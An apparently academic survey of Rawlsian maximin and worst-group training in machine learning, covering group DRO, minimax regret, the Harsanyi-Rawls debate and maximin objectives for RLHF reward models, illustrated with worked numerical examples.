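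| Q | 1.5 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 2.63 | 1 |
| R | 1.8 | 1.9 | 1.9 | 1.9 | 1.88 | 1 |
| S | 2 | 2 | 2 | 10 | 4 | 1, 2 and 3 |

Q is more just than P, because person 1 gains while persons 2 and 3 lose nothing. R is more just than Q, because only person 1 is below the average in either. S is more just than R, because everyone gains. But adding up benefits within the worst-off group would rank P above S, because the three least advantaged people have 7 units in P and 6 in S, and this would make the ranking circular.

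Tungodden and Vallentyne prove that this happens with most of the usual definitions, including any that set the cutoff at a percentage (up to 100%) of the average or the median. As long as the worst-off people fall below the cutoff, the principle never favours the outcome with the lower minimum. In practice it comes close to maximin over individuals. CVaR avoids this because it always averages over the same share of people, even if some of them are as well off as anyone.

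A line at a fixed level, such as the minimum for a decent life, does allow trade-offs, and so does a line a fixed distance above the worst-off person. If that distance is 5 and each person's benefits count only up to the line, levels of 1, 5 and 10 score 12, while 2, 2 and 10 score 11. The first outcome is then more just, although its worst-off person has less. Tungodden and Vallentyne like this second definition best, but they are inclined to think that the same line should apply to both outcomes in a comparison. Their scoring rule can then also produce cycles, in which A is more just than B, B than C, and C than A. They leave open whether another rule would avoid this problem.

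### People who are not users yet

A developer can report a good worst-group result by testing only on current users. Suppose a speech recogniser's users are mostly young people from large cities, and its highest error rate for any group tested is 8%. If the error rate for older rural speakers is 40%, few of them will use the product, so a representative sample of users will hardly include them. The result then depends partly on who has already given up on the product. Hashimoto and colleagues studied this feedback loop in training, but it affects evaluation too.

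Companies also often build a product first for the customers most ready to adopt it, such as young English speakers, and plan to extend it to others later. They can defend this in Rawlsian terms by arguing that quick feedback and plentiful data may speed up development and eventually benefit everyone, including the worst-served. The argument holds only if the company does extend the product and this leaves the worst-served better off than the alternatives would have. Success with the first customers is weak evidence that this will happen, because other languages and dialects often need their own data and design work.

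One response is to require equal performance for all groups from the start. This would keep companies from excluding anyone, but it would bring back the risk of levelling down. A narrower remedy is to include intended and excluded users in the test data and set a date by which the product must work for them. Maximin can then apply to everyone the product is supposed to serve.

### When imperfect groups still help

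No list of groups is complete, so it matters how well worst-group training works with flawed lists. Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025) tested this systematically in *Subgroups Matter for Robust Bias Mitigation*. They started with a chest X-ray model that performed better for one sex. Rebalancing the data between men and women had not helped. Later research found that chest drains and ECG wires appeared in different proportions of men's and women's images, and that the model was using them as signs of disease.

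They recreated this pattern in binary versions of four image and text datasets. In the X-ray version, the model must detect fluid around the lungs, and the misleading cue is a pacemaker. The cue matches the correct answer in 95% of the training images for one sex and 80% for the other, but is uninformative in the test data. The next table shows results for the visible groups, averaged over group DRO and equal sampling. In the X-ray data, the visible groups are the sexes.

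| Groups used in training | Accuracy for the worse-served visible group | Gap between visible groups |
|---|---|---|
| None (average loss) | 70.5% | 6.4 points |
| Random groups | 69.3% | 7.5 points |
| Visible groups | 69.4% | 7.2 points |
| Cue and answer | 77.9% | 3.2 points |
| Cue and answer, half mislabelled | 74.1% | 5.6 points |
| Cue, answer and visible group | 79.2% | 2.0 points |

Training on the groups that showed the gap did not close it, and across the experiments it lowered overall performance in 10 of 16 cases. Giving more weight to one sex cannot stop a model from relying on a cue such as a pacemaker, because in both sexes the cue still matches the answer most of the time. Defining groups by both cue and answer puts the exceptions, such as patients who have a pacemaker but no fluid, in their own groups, so training can give them more weight.

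Imperfect labels for the right groups were still useful. Results got worse once more than a tenth of the labels were wrong, but even with half wrong, group DRO and equal sampling beat average-loss training. The success of probabilistic groups is further evidence that imperfect labels can help. Alloula and colleagues studied only misleading cues, and they knew what the cue was, which developers often do not. They advise developers to investigate why a model fails before choosing groups. Dividing groups more finely made no significant difference in their experiments, so a developer who is unsure which attribute matters may do better to include several.

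## The cost to everyone else, and whether loss measures welfare

Even with well-chosen groups, training for the worst-served group may make a model worse for everyone else, depending on why the model performs poorly for that group.

### When groups compete for one model

Suppose a hospital diagnoses a disease from the level of a marker in the blood. Men have the disease if their level is above 50, and women if theirs is above 40. In each group, 10% of patients have levels spread evenly between 40 and 50. (The numbers are invented.)

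| Cut-off | Error for men | Error for women |
|---|---|---|
| 50 for everyone | 0% | 10% |
| 45 for everyone | 5% | 5% |
| 40 for everyone | 10% | 0% |
| 50 for men, 40 for women | 0% | 0% |

With a shared cut-off, the hospital can lower one group's error only by raising the other's by the same amount. A woman with a marker level of 45 has the disease, while a man with the same level is healthy. Even a very large model cannot label both correctly if the marker is its only input.

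The conflict disappears if the hospital uses separate cut-offs, where the law allows it, or adds a measurement that explains the difference, such as muscle mass. It remains if the records include muscle mass but the model lacks the capacity to use it. In that case, a larger model would help women without harming men.

More data on women helps only if the model is flexible enough to use it. A flexible model with both measurements may learn the rule for women badly if it has few female patients to learn from, and extra examples would correct this without affecting men. A model limited to one cut-off cannot improve in this way. Average-loss training sets the cut-off at 50 when most patients are men and at 40 when most are women, so adding enough data on women would raise the error for men from 0% to 10%.

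Developers might therefore prefer collecting better data to making any group worse off. *Distributive Justice as the Foundational Premise of Fair ML* (2023) considers this option but argues that social inequalities persist even in better data, so some loss to one group may still be unavoidable.

### A group that every model serves badly

The cost to others can be extreme when one group is hard to predict whatever the developer does. Suppose the choice is between two models:

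| | Error for the hard group | Error for the other group | Largest excess over the lowest achievable error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 30% | 25% | 20 points |
| Model 2 | 31% | 6% | 1 point |
| Lowest achievable error | 30% | 5% | – |

Worst-group training picks model 1, because 30% is below 31%. The hard group does one point better than it would under model 2, but the other group does nineteen points worse. Average-loss training would pick model 2 unless the hard group made up more than 95% of users.

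The hard group determines the choice because no available model can reduce its error below 30%. Agarwal and Zhang (2022), in *Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust Machine Learning under Distribution Shift*, propose minimising the largest regret, where a group's regret is its loss minus its lowest achievable loss. This is Słowik and Bottou's calibrated objective with their recommended constants, and it selects model 2. The rule comes from decision theory. *The Harsanyi-Rawls Debate* (2021) lists Leonard Savage's minimax regret beside Wald's maximin among the rules for choosing when the probabilities are unknown.

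Agarwal and Zhang illustrate the problem with a model that must predict a number and is scored by squared error. In one population the number is always 0.1. In the other it is 0 or 1 with equal probability. The developer must predict either 0.3 or 0.6 for everyone. A prediction of 0.3 has expected losses of 0.04 and 0.29 in the two populations, while 0.6 has losses of 0.25 and 0.26. DRO selects 0.6 because its worst loss is slightly lower, although this prediction is far too high for the first population. Randomness accounts for 0.25 of the loss in the second population, whatever the prediction. Minimax regret instead measures how much each loss exceeds the lower of the two possible losses in that population. It selects 0.3, whose largest regret is 0.03, compared with 0.21 for 0.6.

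They also prove that, with $n$ training examples, the method's largest regret exceeds the lowest possible value by an amount that shrinks like $B/\sqrt{n}$, where $B$ is the largest factor by which the reweighting increases any example's weight. For a group that makes up a tenth of the data, $B$ is 10. With squared loss and a convex set of models, the excess shrinks faster, like $B/n$.

However, minimax regret gives absolute priority to the group with the largest shortfall, so it can be as lopsided as maximin. Agarwal and Zhang also give an example of this, in which model U has errors of 0% and 100% for two groups, V has 50% and 90%, and W has 51% and 40%. The largest regrets are 60 points for U, 50 for V and 51 for W, so minimax regret selects V. Compared with W, V lowers the first group's error by one point and raises the second group's by fifty. Group DRO selects W, which Agarwal and Zhang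 call arguably the right choice. The minimax regret result also depends on including U, a model nobody would release. Without U, the first group's lowest achievable error would be 50%, W's largest regret would be one point, and minimax regret would select W.

### What the lowest achievable error can hide

Minimax regret requires the developer to estimate each group's lowest achievable loss, usually by training a separate model for the group. This is difficult when the group is small. The model may memorise the training examples, which makes the estimate too low, or learn too little from them to do well on new data, which makes the estimate too high.

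The method also assumes that the group has no complaint about the lowest achievable error itself, even though that error depends on the present data, measurements and types of model. Suppose the hard group speaks a dialect of which the company has collected few recordings, so the lowest achievable error for them is 30%. Model 2 makes an error in 31% of their cases, but because their regret is only one point, it appears to serve them very well. Regret leaves out the errors that the company could have prevented by collecting more recordings.

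If more recordings would cut the hard group's lowest achievable error to 10%, its true regret under model 2 would be 21 points. Model 1's largest regret would be 20 points, so minimax regret would select model 1 again. Neither model does much for the dialect speakers, who would gain far more from the recordings. It therefore seems best to use regret to choose among finished models and the groups' actual error rates to decide where to collect data.

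Otsuka (2025), in *Reciprocity, Justifiability to Each, and the Difference Principle*, holds that it matters morally whether particular individuals are better or worse off than they could have been, and that Rawls and his utilitarian opponents both overlook this. But Otsuka uses the idea to defend the difference principle rather than replace it. And for the dialect speakers, the alternatives include a system trained on more of their speech.

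### Harsanyi's objection

Choosing model 1 over model 2 illustrates an objection to Rawls by the economist John Harsanyi. *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?* (Harsanyi 1975) imagines a society of two people whose material needs are met. The society has an indivisible surplus that could pay either for advanced lessons for a person with exceptional mathematical ability and a passion for the subject, or for training that would slightly help a person with a severe intellectual disability. The difference principle requires the training, however small the benefit. Harsanyi found it even more disturbing that the worst-off person's interests would still take priority if many other people had to go without higher education as a result.

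Another of Harsanyi's examples is less convincing. A doctor has enough antibiotic for only one of two pneumonia patients. One is otherwise healthy, and the other has terminal cancer and would gain only a few months. Harsanyi says the difference principle favours the cancer patient, who is less fortunate. But if whoever goes untreated will die of pneumonia, the worst outcome is arguably the same either way, and leximin then favours the patient who would live longer.

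One of Rawls's replies appeals to Kant's principle that people are ends in themselves. He argues that society treats a person as a means if it puts someone else's interests first merely because that produces more total satisfaction. Harsanyi answers that refusing someone a resource they had no prior right to is not using them as a means. If it were, giving absolute priority to someone's trivial need would treat everyone else as a means.

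Rawls (1974), in *Some Reasons for the Maximin Criterion*, distinguishes maximin as a standard of fair distribution from maximin as a rule for choice under uncertainty, and defends the standard without relying on the rule. This answers another of Harsanyi's examples, in which someone who follows maximin must turn down an excellent job in Chicago because the plane there might crash. Rawls had himself accepted that the rule can fail. It always selects an option that yields $1/n$ or 1 over one that yields 0 or $n$, which he agreed is irrational once $n$ is large enough.

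Rawls also replies, in his 1974 paper, that maximin is "a macro not a micro principle", which does not tell a doctor how to treat patients. Harsanyi objects that the examples have nothing to do with scale, because a health service whose decisions affect hundreds of thousands of people must also choose between giving priority to the patients who would benefit most and to those with the least hope. He asks how many people a situation must involve before different moral principles apply.

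Neither Harsanyi's position on scale nor Rawls's helps a developer justify model 1. Harsanyi rejects maximin for small choices as well as for whole societies, and Rawls applies it only to a society's basic institutions, not to the choice of a speech recogniser. The developer needs a different argument, such as uncertainty about who will use the system, or evidence that such lopsided choices are rare. There is some evidence of this in Sagawa and colleagues' main comparison, where group DRO lowered average accuracy by at most 3.5 points and raised worst-group accuracy by at least 11.

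Harsanyi accepted maximin as an approximation, useful for studying income taxes, for example, because it requires little detailed comparison of people's utilities. Rawls similarly thought that a sufficiently risk-averse form of average utilitarianism might come so close to the difference principle that people would choose the difference principle for its simplicity. According to Moehler (2018), in *The Rawls-Harsanyi dispute*, the remaining disagreement is about moral ideals rather than technical questions of decision theory. Rawls's thought experiment withholds probabilities to represent autonomy, reciprocity and impartiality, while Harsanyi's gives the chooser an equal chance of being anyone to represent impersonality.

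Power means and tilted losses avoid the objection at any finite setting, because a large enough gain to other groups can outweigh a tiny loss to the worst-off. If the two groups are the same size, a power mean selects model 2 for any exponent below about 7.2. Rank weights also select model 2 unless the worst-served group has more than 95% of the weight. Leximin still selects model 1, because the two models are not tied on the worst-served group. The relaxed minimax algorithm selects model 2 if the limit on group error is 31%, but model 1 if the limit is 30.9%.

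### Equal errors, unequal harm

These comparisons treat an error as equally harmful to everyone. Suppose an agency wrongly rejects 10% of benefit claims from families without savings and 15% from families with savings. If a wrong rejection does five times as much harm to a family without savings, the expected harm per claim is more than three times as high for those families. Worst-group training would still prioritize the families with savings because their error rate is higher.

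The kind of error matters too. *Distributive Justice as the Foundational Premise of Fair ML* assigns a separate utility to each combination of decision and fact. Its example is a cancer drug with serious side effects for some patients, with utilities measured in years of healthy life lost:

| | Patient would have no side effects | Patient would have side effects |
|---|---|---|
| Treated | 0 | −0.8 |
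| Untreated | −0.4 | −0.4 |

Suppose a drug benefits patients on average if their chance of avoiding side effects is above 50%, and a hospital treats exactly those patients. It treats a smaller share of minority patients because they are more prone to side effects. A rule requiring equal treatment rates would push the hospital to treat minority patients the drug would harm on average and to refuse majority patients it would help. Both groups would probably be worse off.

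In this example, wrongly treating a patient and wrongly refusing one each do 0.4 years of harm, so the error rate happens to measure the harm correctly. If the side effects took away 1.6 years instead of 0.8, a wrong treatment would do three times as much harm as a wrong refusal. A developer can allow for this by multiplying the loss on each example by the harm the mistake would do, and group DRO then works as before. But somebody has to supply the harm figures, because the training data do not contain them.

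Even with the right costs, the group with the worst predictions may not be the worst off. Suppose the drug would cause side effects in 20% of the majority and 60% of the minority, and the model decides wrongly for 20% of the majority and 5% of the minority. Using the utilities in the table, the average losses are:

| Years of healthy life lost | Majority | Minority |
|---|---|---|
| With perfect decisions | 0.08 | 0.24 |
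| Added by errors | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| Total | 0.16 | 0.26 |

Worst-group training would give priority to the majority, although the minority is worse off. An error rate is a kind of regret, since it measures how far people fall short of what perfect predictions would give them, whereas priority to the worse off depends on how badly off people are in total. Yet applying maximin to that total would not help the minority much either, because better predictions could save its members only 0.02 years on average, and a safer drug would help them more.

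Buijsman (2023), in *Navigating Fairness Measures and Trade-Offs*, applies Rawls in a different order, first identifying the most vulnerable group and then choosing the fairness measure that affects it most. In lending, equal approval rates can give members of a poorer group more loans they cannot afford, and the resulting defaults leave them poorer still. Buijsman therefore pays most attention to wrong approvals in this case. This is closer to Rawls than looking for the group with the highest error rate, because priority depends on facts about people's lives. The developer still has to count wrong refusals, because otherwise a bank could avoid every wrong approval by lending to nobody.

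### The welfare weights behind a classifier

A developer can also start with a finished model and work out whose welfare it favours. Hu and Chen (2019), in *Fair Classification and Social Welfare*, imagine a planner who distributes a benefit so as to maximise a weighted sum of people's utilities, $\sum_i w_i u_i$. They show that for any classifier's decisions there are weights under which the planner would make the same ones. If the benefit is divisible, the planner's best allocation satisfies

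$$w_i = \frac{k}{m_i},$$

where $m_i$ is how much person $i$ would gain from slightly more of the benefit and $k$ is a constant. If a little more credit would help one applicant twice as much as another, and the allocation still does not shift towards that applicant, the implied weight on their welfare is half the other's. For yes-or-no decisions the weights are less informative, because many different sets can lead to the same decisions.

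Hu and Chen also tested whether fairer classifiers benefit the groups they are supposed to protect. They trained linear classifiers on the Adult income data with a limit on the disparity between men and women, and counted each favourable prediction as a benefit. Tightening the limit sometimes gave both groups fewer favourable predictions, and sometimes raised the training loss without changing anyone's prediction. The second result is possible because the limit applies to a smooth substitute for the decisions, based on people's distances from the decision boundary, and those distances can change without anyone crossing the boundary.

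These results concern limits on disparity rather than worst-group training, but group DRO usually relies on a smooth substitute too. A common training loss, the negative logarithm of the probability a model gives to the correct answer, falls from 1.61 to 0.92 when that probability rises from 20% to 40%. With a cut-off of 50%, though, the decision is still wrong and the person is no better off. Hu and Chen's measure of welfare is also flawed, because a favourable decision can do harm, as in the loan and drug examples.

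### Individuals and groups

*What's Distributive Justice Got to Do with It?* argues that researchers have confused two questions. The first is how benefits should be divided among individuals, which is the main concern of theories of distributive justice. No real system achieves the ideal division, so the second is whether departures from it fall more heavily on some groups. Measures of group fairness address only the second question. A bank that decides on loans by tossing a coin treats all groups alike but ignores whether each applicant can repay.

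The paper illustrates the difference with the hourly wages of six people, three from group A and three from a marginalised group B. The groups are about equal in talent and motivation.

| Hourly wage | €10 | €20 | €30 | €40 | €50 | €60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed distribution | A | B | A | B | A | B |
| Divided distribution | B | B | B | A | A | A |

Maximin and leximin over individuals rank the two distributions equally because the wages are the same. But the divided distribution puts all of group B at the bottom, which suggests unequal opportunities. Maximin over group averages ranks the mixed distribution higher, because its lower group average is €30 instead of €20. Worst-group training can therefore detect a pattern that maximin over individuals misses.

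The paper therefore adds a test to its measure of how the worst-off 5% of people fare. A model passes if members of each group are about equally likely to be in that 5%. The two aims can conflict, since a change may make the worst-off 5% better off while drawing more of them from one group. One option is to consider only models that pass the test and choose the one that is best for the worst-off individuals. This follows Rawls, who put fair equality of opportunity before the difference principle.

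## Worst-group objectives for language models trained on human preferences

People often disagree about which of two replies is better even when neither contains a mistake, so counting errors cannot measure how well a language model serves each group of users. Developers commonly train language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which a reward model uses people's choices between replies to learn to predict how much they will like a reply. Since 2024, researchers have applied maximin to these predicted rewards.

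### How one reward model combines conflicting preferences

RLHF starts from a language model that can already follow instructions, known as the reference policy. The model writes two replies to a prompt, and an annotator chooses the better one. From many such choices, the reward model learns to give each reply $y$ a score $r(y)$, usually with the Bradley–Terry formula

$$P(y \text{ beats } y') = \sigma\big(r(y) - r(y')\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}.$$

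If two replies have equal scores, the formula predicts an even split among annotators. If one leads by a point, it predicts that 73% will choose that reply. Training then adjusts the language model's policy $\pi$ to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[r(y)] \;-\; \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}).$$

The KL term measures how far the policy has moved from the reference policy $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, and the developer sets $\beta$ to control how far it moves.

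*MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) shows that a single reward model fits the average of the groups' choice probabilities, weighted by each group's share of the annotators. Suppose 80% of annotators choose a cheerful reply over a plain one nine times in ten, while the other 20% choose the plain one nine times in ten. The cheerful reply wins 74% of the comparisons. The reward model scores it about one point higher, as it would if every annotator chose it 74% of the time, and training makes cheerful replies more common for everyone.

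Averaging people's choices is different from averaging their welfare. *The Sign Estimator* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2025) describes a population in which 70% slightly prefer one option and 30% strongly prefer another. If the first option is worth 1 point more to the majority and 10 points less to the minority, its average utility is 2.3 points lower. It still wins 51% of comparisons, because the minority can only choose the other option every time, however strongly they prefer it. A single reward model therefore ranks the first option higher, so utilitarians have reason to object to using one too.

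With more than two possible replies, the majority's favourite does not always win. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) explain in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that a sufficiently flexible reward model ranks replies by their Borda score, the chance that a random annotator prefers the reply to a random alternative. If 60% of annotators rank three replies A, B, C and the other 40% rank them B, C, A, then B scores 70% and A only 60%, because nobody ranks B last. But many developers first replace the votes on each pair with the majority's choice, which would make A win in this example.

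Pooling people's choices can also hide a compromise. *Provable Pluralistic Alignment* (Zhong, Gao and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which half the population assigns replies A, B and C rewards of 1, ½ and 0, and the other half assigns them 0, ½ and 1. Every pair of replies splits the population evenly, so a single reward model would score all three equally. Separate reward models for the two halves would show that B gives everyone ½, while A and C each give half the population nothing. Maximin selects B if the model must always give the same reply. A policy that gave A half the time and C half the time would also give both halves an expected reward of ½.

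### MaxMin-RLHF

Chakraborty and colleagues learn a separate reward model for each group and then train the language model for the group with the lowest expected reward. The developer chooses the number of groups but does not need to know who belongs to which. An expectation-maximisation algorithm sorts the annotators by repeating two steps:

1. Assign each annotator to the group whose reward model gives their recorded choices the highest probability.
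2. Retrain each reward model on the choices of the annotators now assigned to it.

Suppose an annotator has made three choices. One reward model gives those choices probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, and another gives them 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6. The products are 0.50 and 0.12, so the annotator joins the first group.

Training the language model also proceeds in rounds. Each round estimates every group's expected reward under the current policy, then adjusts the policy to raise the lowest one, with the usual penalty for moving away from the reference policy. All the weight therefore goes to one group at a time, as in the early group DRO algorithm that Sagawa and colleagues found unstable in some settings.

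The first experiment used GPT-2, a small early language model, to write film reviews. An 80% majority preferred positive reviews, and a 20% minority preferred short ones. Training with a single reward model made the reviews positive but left them long, whereas max-min training made them positive and short. This is an easy case because the majority didn't care about length and the minority didn't care about sentiment, so a short, positive review could satisfy both groups.

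A second experiment used the language model Tulu2-7B. GPT-4 simulated annotators from two groups, following written descriptions of each group's preferences. Chakraborty and colleagues varied the ratio of majority to minority annotators and measured how often a single reward model predicted each group's choices. They then trained language models and had GPT-4 compare their replies with those of the original Tulu2-7B by each group's standards. A win rate above 50% means training improved the replies for that group.

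| Training | Reward model accuracy: majority | Minority | Win rate: majority | Minority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single reward, 1:1 | 66.8% | 70.4% | 56.0% | 52.0% |
| Single reward, 2:1 | 72.8% | 48.8% | 57.8% | 44.0% |
| Single reward, 6:1 | 72.4% | 45.2% | 54.8% | 48.0% |
| Single reward, 10:1 | 71.6% | 42.0% | 55.1% | 45.1% |
| Max-min | – | – | 57.5% | 60.0% |

As the majority grew, the single reward model's accuracy for the minority fell from 70.4% to 42.0%, which is worse than guessing. Most of the drop had occurred by the time the majority was twice as large as the minority. At 10:1, training on the single reward made replies worse for the minority than no training. Max-min training raised the minority's win rate to 60.0% with no apparent harm to the majority. On two other pairs of groups at 10:1, the minority's win rate was 56.0% with max-min training and 46.0% with a single reward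 for one pair, and 55.6% and 45.0% for the other.

These comparisons probably overstate what maximin contributes. Chakraborty and colleagues appear to have trained the max-min reward models on evenly split annotators, so a fairer comparison is with a single reward model trained on a 1:1 split. By that comparison, the minority gains 8.0 points in the table and only 2.0 and 2.9 points on the other two pairs. With 50 evaluation prompts, the standard error of a win rate is about 7 points. As on the image datasets, balancing the data may account for much of the improvement.

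The tests also only loosely resemble real disagreement. GPT-4 both simulated the annotators and judged the results, and each test had only two groups. The algorithm sorted every simulated user into the correct group after four rounds, but real people's preferences are unlikely to fall into such clear groups.

### When the minority is small

A separate reward model for a group is limited by that group's own data. Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2025), in *SharedRep-RLHF*, repeated the film-review experiment with different minority shares and found that MaxMin-RLHF came close to parity only when the minority supplied at least about 20% of the data. Below that, MaxMin-RLHF's replies served the minority worse as the minority's share shrank.

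The remedy in SharedRep-RLHF relies on what the groups have in common. Annotators may disagree about length but all prefer replies that make sense. The method learns a small set of features from everyone's choices and uses each group's own choices only to learn how much weight that group gives each feature. The maximin objective stays the same. In tests on film reviews, mathematical reasoning and dialogue, SharedRep-RLHF improved win rates by up to 20% over MaxMin-RLHF, especially for small minorities.

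### Group robust preference optimisation

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a language model on people's choices without a separate reward model. It scores a reply by how much more likely the trained policy is to produce it than the reference policy was. Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*, apply group DRO to this method:

$$\min_\pi \max_g \; \mathbb{E}_g\!\left[-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y^+)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^+)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi(y^-)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^-)}\right)\right].$$

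Here $y^+$ is the reply the annotator chose and $y^-$ the one they rejected. If $\beta = 1$ and training has doubled the probability of the chosen reply and halved that of the other, the formula gives the annotator's choice a probability of 80% and a loss of 0.22. The algorithm raises the weights of groups with high losses in the same gradual way as group DRO. (Ramesh and colleagues abbreviate their method GRPO, which more often stands for group relative policy optimisation, a different technique discussed below.)

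Each prompt also includes the group's name, so the model can give different groups different replies. This makes the moral problem much easier than in MaxMin-RLHF, where everyone gets the same policy. Ramesh and colleagues show that the same policy is ideal for both the worst group and the average, because it can give each group its own best reply. The groups compete only if the model has too little capacity or data to learn all their preferences.

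Ramesh and colleagues tested the method on Gemma-2B, a language model with about 2 billion parameters, using survey answers from Nigeria, Egypt, India, China and Japan, with between 309 and 712 questions per country. For each question, they treated a country's most popular answer as the chosen reply and a random other answer as the rejected one. The robust method lowered the worst country's loss, raised its accuracy and narrowed the gap between countries. The model had been worse from the start at ranking answers from the two worst-served groups, apparently Egypt and Japan, even though other countries had less data.

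The training data include only each country's most popular answer, so an opinion held by 45% of Nigerians has no effect on training if 55% hold another. The method therefore applies maximin across countries but majority rule within each one. Ramesh and colleagues acknowledge that it offers little advantage when groups are balanced and equally easy to learn, and that it can lower average performance. They suggest using a parameter to mix the average and worst-case objectives, but leave open how to set it.

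Jian and Yang (2026), in *TPO*, extend this approach to cases where a group's prompts or preferences change after training. They also limit how far the group weights can move from the groups' shares of the training data. If a minority supplies 10% of the data and the limit is 10 percentage points, its weight can rise to at most 20%. They treat groups as a source of uncertainty about future users and do not claim that the worst-served group deserves priority. Halving their error bound would take 16 times as many comparisons from the smallest group.

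### Whether the lowest reward belongs to the worst-off

MaxMin-RLHF assumes that the group with the lowest reward is the worst off, but people's choices cannot establish this. The Bradley–Terry formula uses only differences between scores, so adding a constant to every score leaves all predictions unchanged, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out. The constant is harmless with one reward model because every reply's score changes by the same amount. With a separate reward model for each group, maximin compares scores measured from a different arbitrary zero for each group.

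Suppose younger and older users disagree about how long replies should be. The last three columns differ only by a constant, so they predict the same choices by older users.

| Reply | Younger users' reward | Older users' reward | Older users, plus 2 | Older users, minus 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 3 | 1 | 3 | −1 |
| Medium | 2 | 2.5 | 4.5 | 0.5 |
| Long | 1 | 3 | 5 | 1 |
| Maximin choice | – | Medium | Short | Long |

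A developer who applies maximin could choose any of the three replies, depending on a constant that no data can determine. In practice, that constant may depend on how training happened to initialise or rescale each reward model. The constant does not affect the ranking by average reward, which puts the medium reply first if the groups are equally large. Averaging requires only that gains and losses be comparable across groups, whereas maximin requires that reward levels be comparable.

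Some reward models, such as the one in SharedRep-RLHF, have no free constant because the reward is a weighted sum of a reply's features. But the zero point of the reward then depends on how the developer codes those features. Adding the same amount to one feature of every reply leaves all predicted choices unchanged but shifts each group's rewards by a different amount, because the groups weight the feature differently.

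The scale is also uncertain. The formula puts two replies one point apart if a group chooses the better one 73% of the time, and 2.9 points apart if it does so 95% of the time. The smaller gap may mean that the group cares less, or that its members were less attentive or disagreed with each other. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (2025) argues that choice frequencies can badly misrepresent how important an improvement is. Nearly everyone will choose a reply without a spelling mistake over the same reply with one, and the correct dose of a medicine over a dangerous one, so the formula would make these gaps about equal.

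*ResponseRank* (2025) points out that if annotators compare poems with poems and code with code but never one with the other, the data give no basis for saying that a poem is better than a program. Likewise, the data give no basis for saying that one group is more satisfied than another, because annotators compare replies but never compare their own satisfaction with someone else's.

In *SharedRep-RLHF*, Mukherjee and colleagues prove, under their assumptions, that the group with the lowest reward is the one whose rewards lead to the policy with the highest entropy, meaning the one that spreads its probability most widely over replies. Weak preferences tend to produce such a policy, so maximin may give absolute priority to the people who care least about the outcome rather than to the most disadvantaged.

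### Setting a common zero

One reply to this objection is to measure each group's gain over the reference policy:

$$\max_\pi \min_u \Big(\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r_u] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}[r_u]\Big).$$

Any constant in a group's reward $r_u$ appears in both terms and cancels. If the reference policy in the example gives short, medium and long replies equally often, the medium reply does not change younger users' reward and raises older users' reward by a third of a point. Each of the other two replies lowers one group's reward by at least a point, so maximin now selects the medium reply whatever the constants are. Chakraborty and colleagues trained on the raw rewards but measured success in a similar way, by win rates over the original model.

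However, the group that has gained least may not be the worst off. If the reference policy already gives younger users excellent replies and older users poor ones, equal gains will preserve the difference. Younger users may even get priority because their replies have less room to improve.

Economists use the same device in bargaining theory, with a fallback outcome in place of the reference policy. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) compares three solutions. The egalitarian solution maximises the smallest gain over the fallback, as in the formula above. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each party the same fraction of its largest possible gain. The Nash solution maximises the product of the gains, so rescaling one party's utility doesn't change it.

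In the paper's example, two people divide a pie. One person's utility equals their share, while the other is more averse to risk and has a utility equal to the square root of their share. The Nash solution gives the risk-averse person a third of the pie, and the other two solutions give them 38%. Nash bargaining needs no common scale for the two people's utilities, so it cannot take account of who needs the pie more.

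In *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) measure a person's welfare by how much better they do under the model than under a coin toss between the two options. Their framework can limit the harm to any person or group, and maximising the welfare of the worst-off person is a special case. They applied it to people's real preferences about kidney allocation, food donations, chatbot replies and trolley problems.

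Measuring people's gains from a common zero can still give the wrong person priority if the gains are not on a common scale. Suppose a model must settle two questions for Ann and Bob. On each question, getting the preferred option rather than the other is worth 0.1 to Ann and 5 to Bob. They agree on the first question and disagree on the second. If the model settles the first as both want and decides the second in Ann's favour with probability $p$, their total expected gains over a coin toss on each question are $0.1p$ for Ann and $5 - 5p$ for Bob. Maximin maximises the lower of these gains, which requires $p$ to be about 0.98, so it almost always overrides Bob's strong preference in favour of Ann's slight one.

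Group robust preference optimisation avoids arbitrary constants because its loss depends only on differences in scores. But a high loss means the model predicts a group's choices badly, perhaps because the group's members disagree. If they split 60 to 40 on every pair of replies, no model can bring the group's average loss below 0.67, whereas the loss for a group that splits 95 to 5 can reach 0.20. Training would keep prioritising the divided group however well the model served it. Minimax regret is meant to handle such hard-to-predict groups.

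Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, therefore compare each group with its own best achievable result. Their measure, distortion, is the group's average welfare under the best fixed mix of replies near the reference policy, divided by its actual welfare. A distortion of 1.25 means the group gets 80% of the welfare it would have under that mix. As in Ramesh and colleagues' method, the model receives the user's group memberships and can respond accordingly.

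With enough data, they guarantee every group a distortion of at most

$$\frac{\beta}{2}\cdot\frac{e^{\beta}+1}{e^{\beta}-1},$$

where $\beta$ now measures how reliably people choose the option they value more. At $\beta = 1$, each group gets at least 92% of its benchmark, but at $\beta = 5$ the guarantee falls to 39%. More reliable choices make the guarantee weaker because someone who always picks their favourite gives no sign of how strongly they prefer it. The data requirement again depends on group size, and a group that makes up 1% of users needs about ten times as many comparisons in total as one that makes up 10%.

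Brodkey and colleagues tested the method on people's ratings of four coffees. The algorithm learned from one simulated choice per person, and other people's ratings measured welfare directly. The worst-served group had an average distortion of 1.08, meaning it received 93% of its benchmark welfare. With Nash learning from human feedback, which looks for a single mix of replies that no other mix beats in head-to-head comparisons, the worst-served group's distortion was 1.28, or 78% of benchmark welfare.

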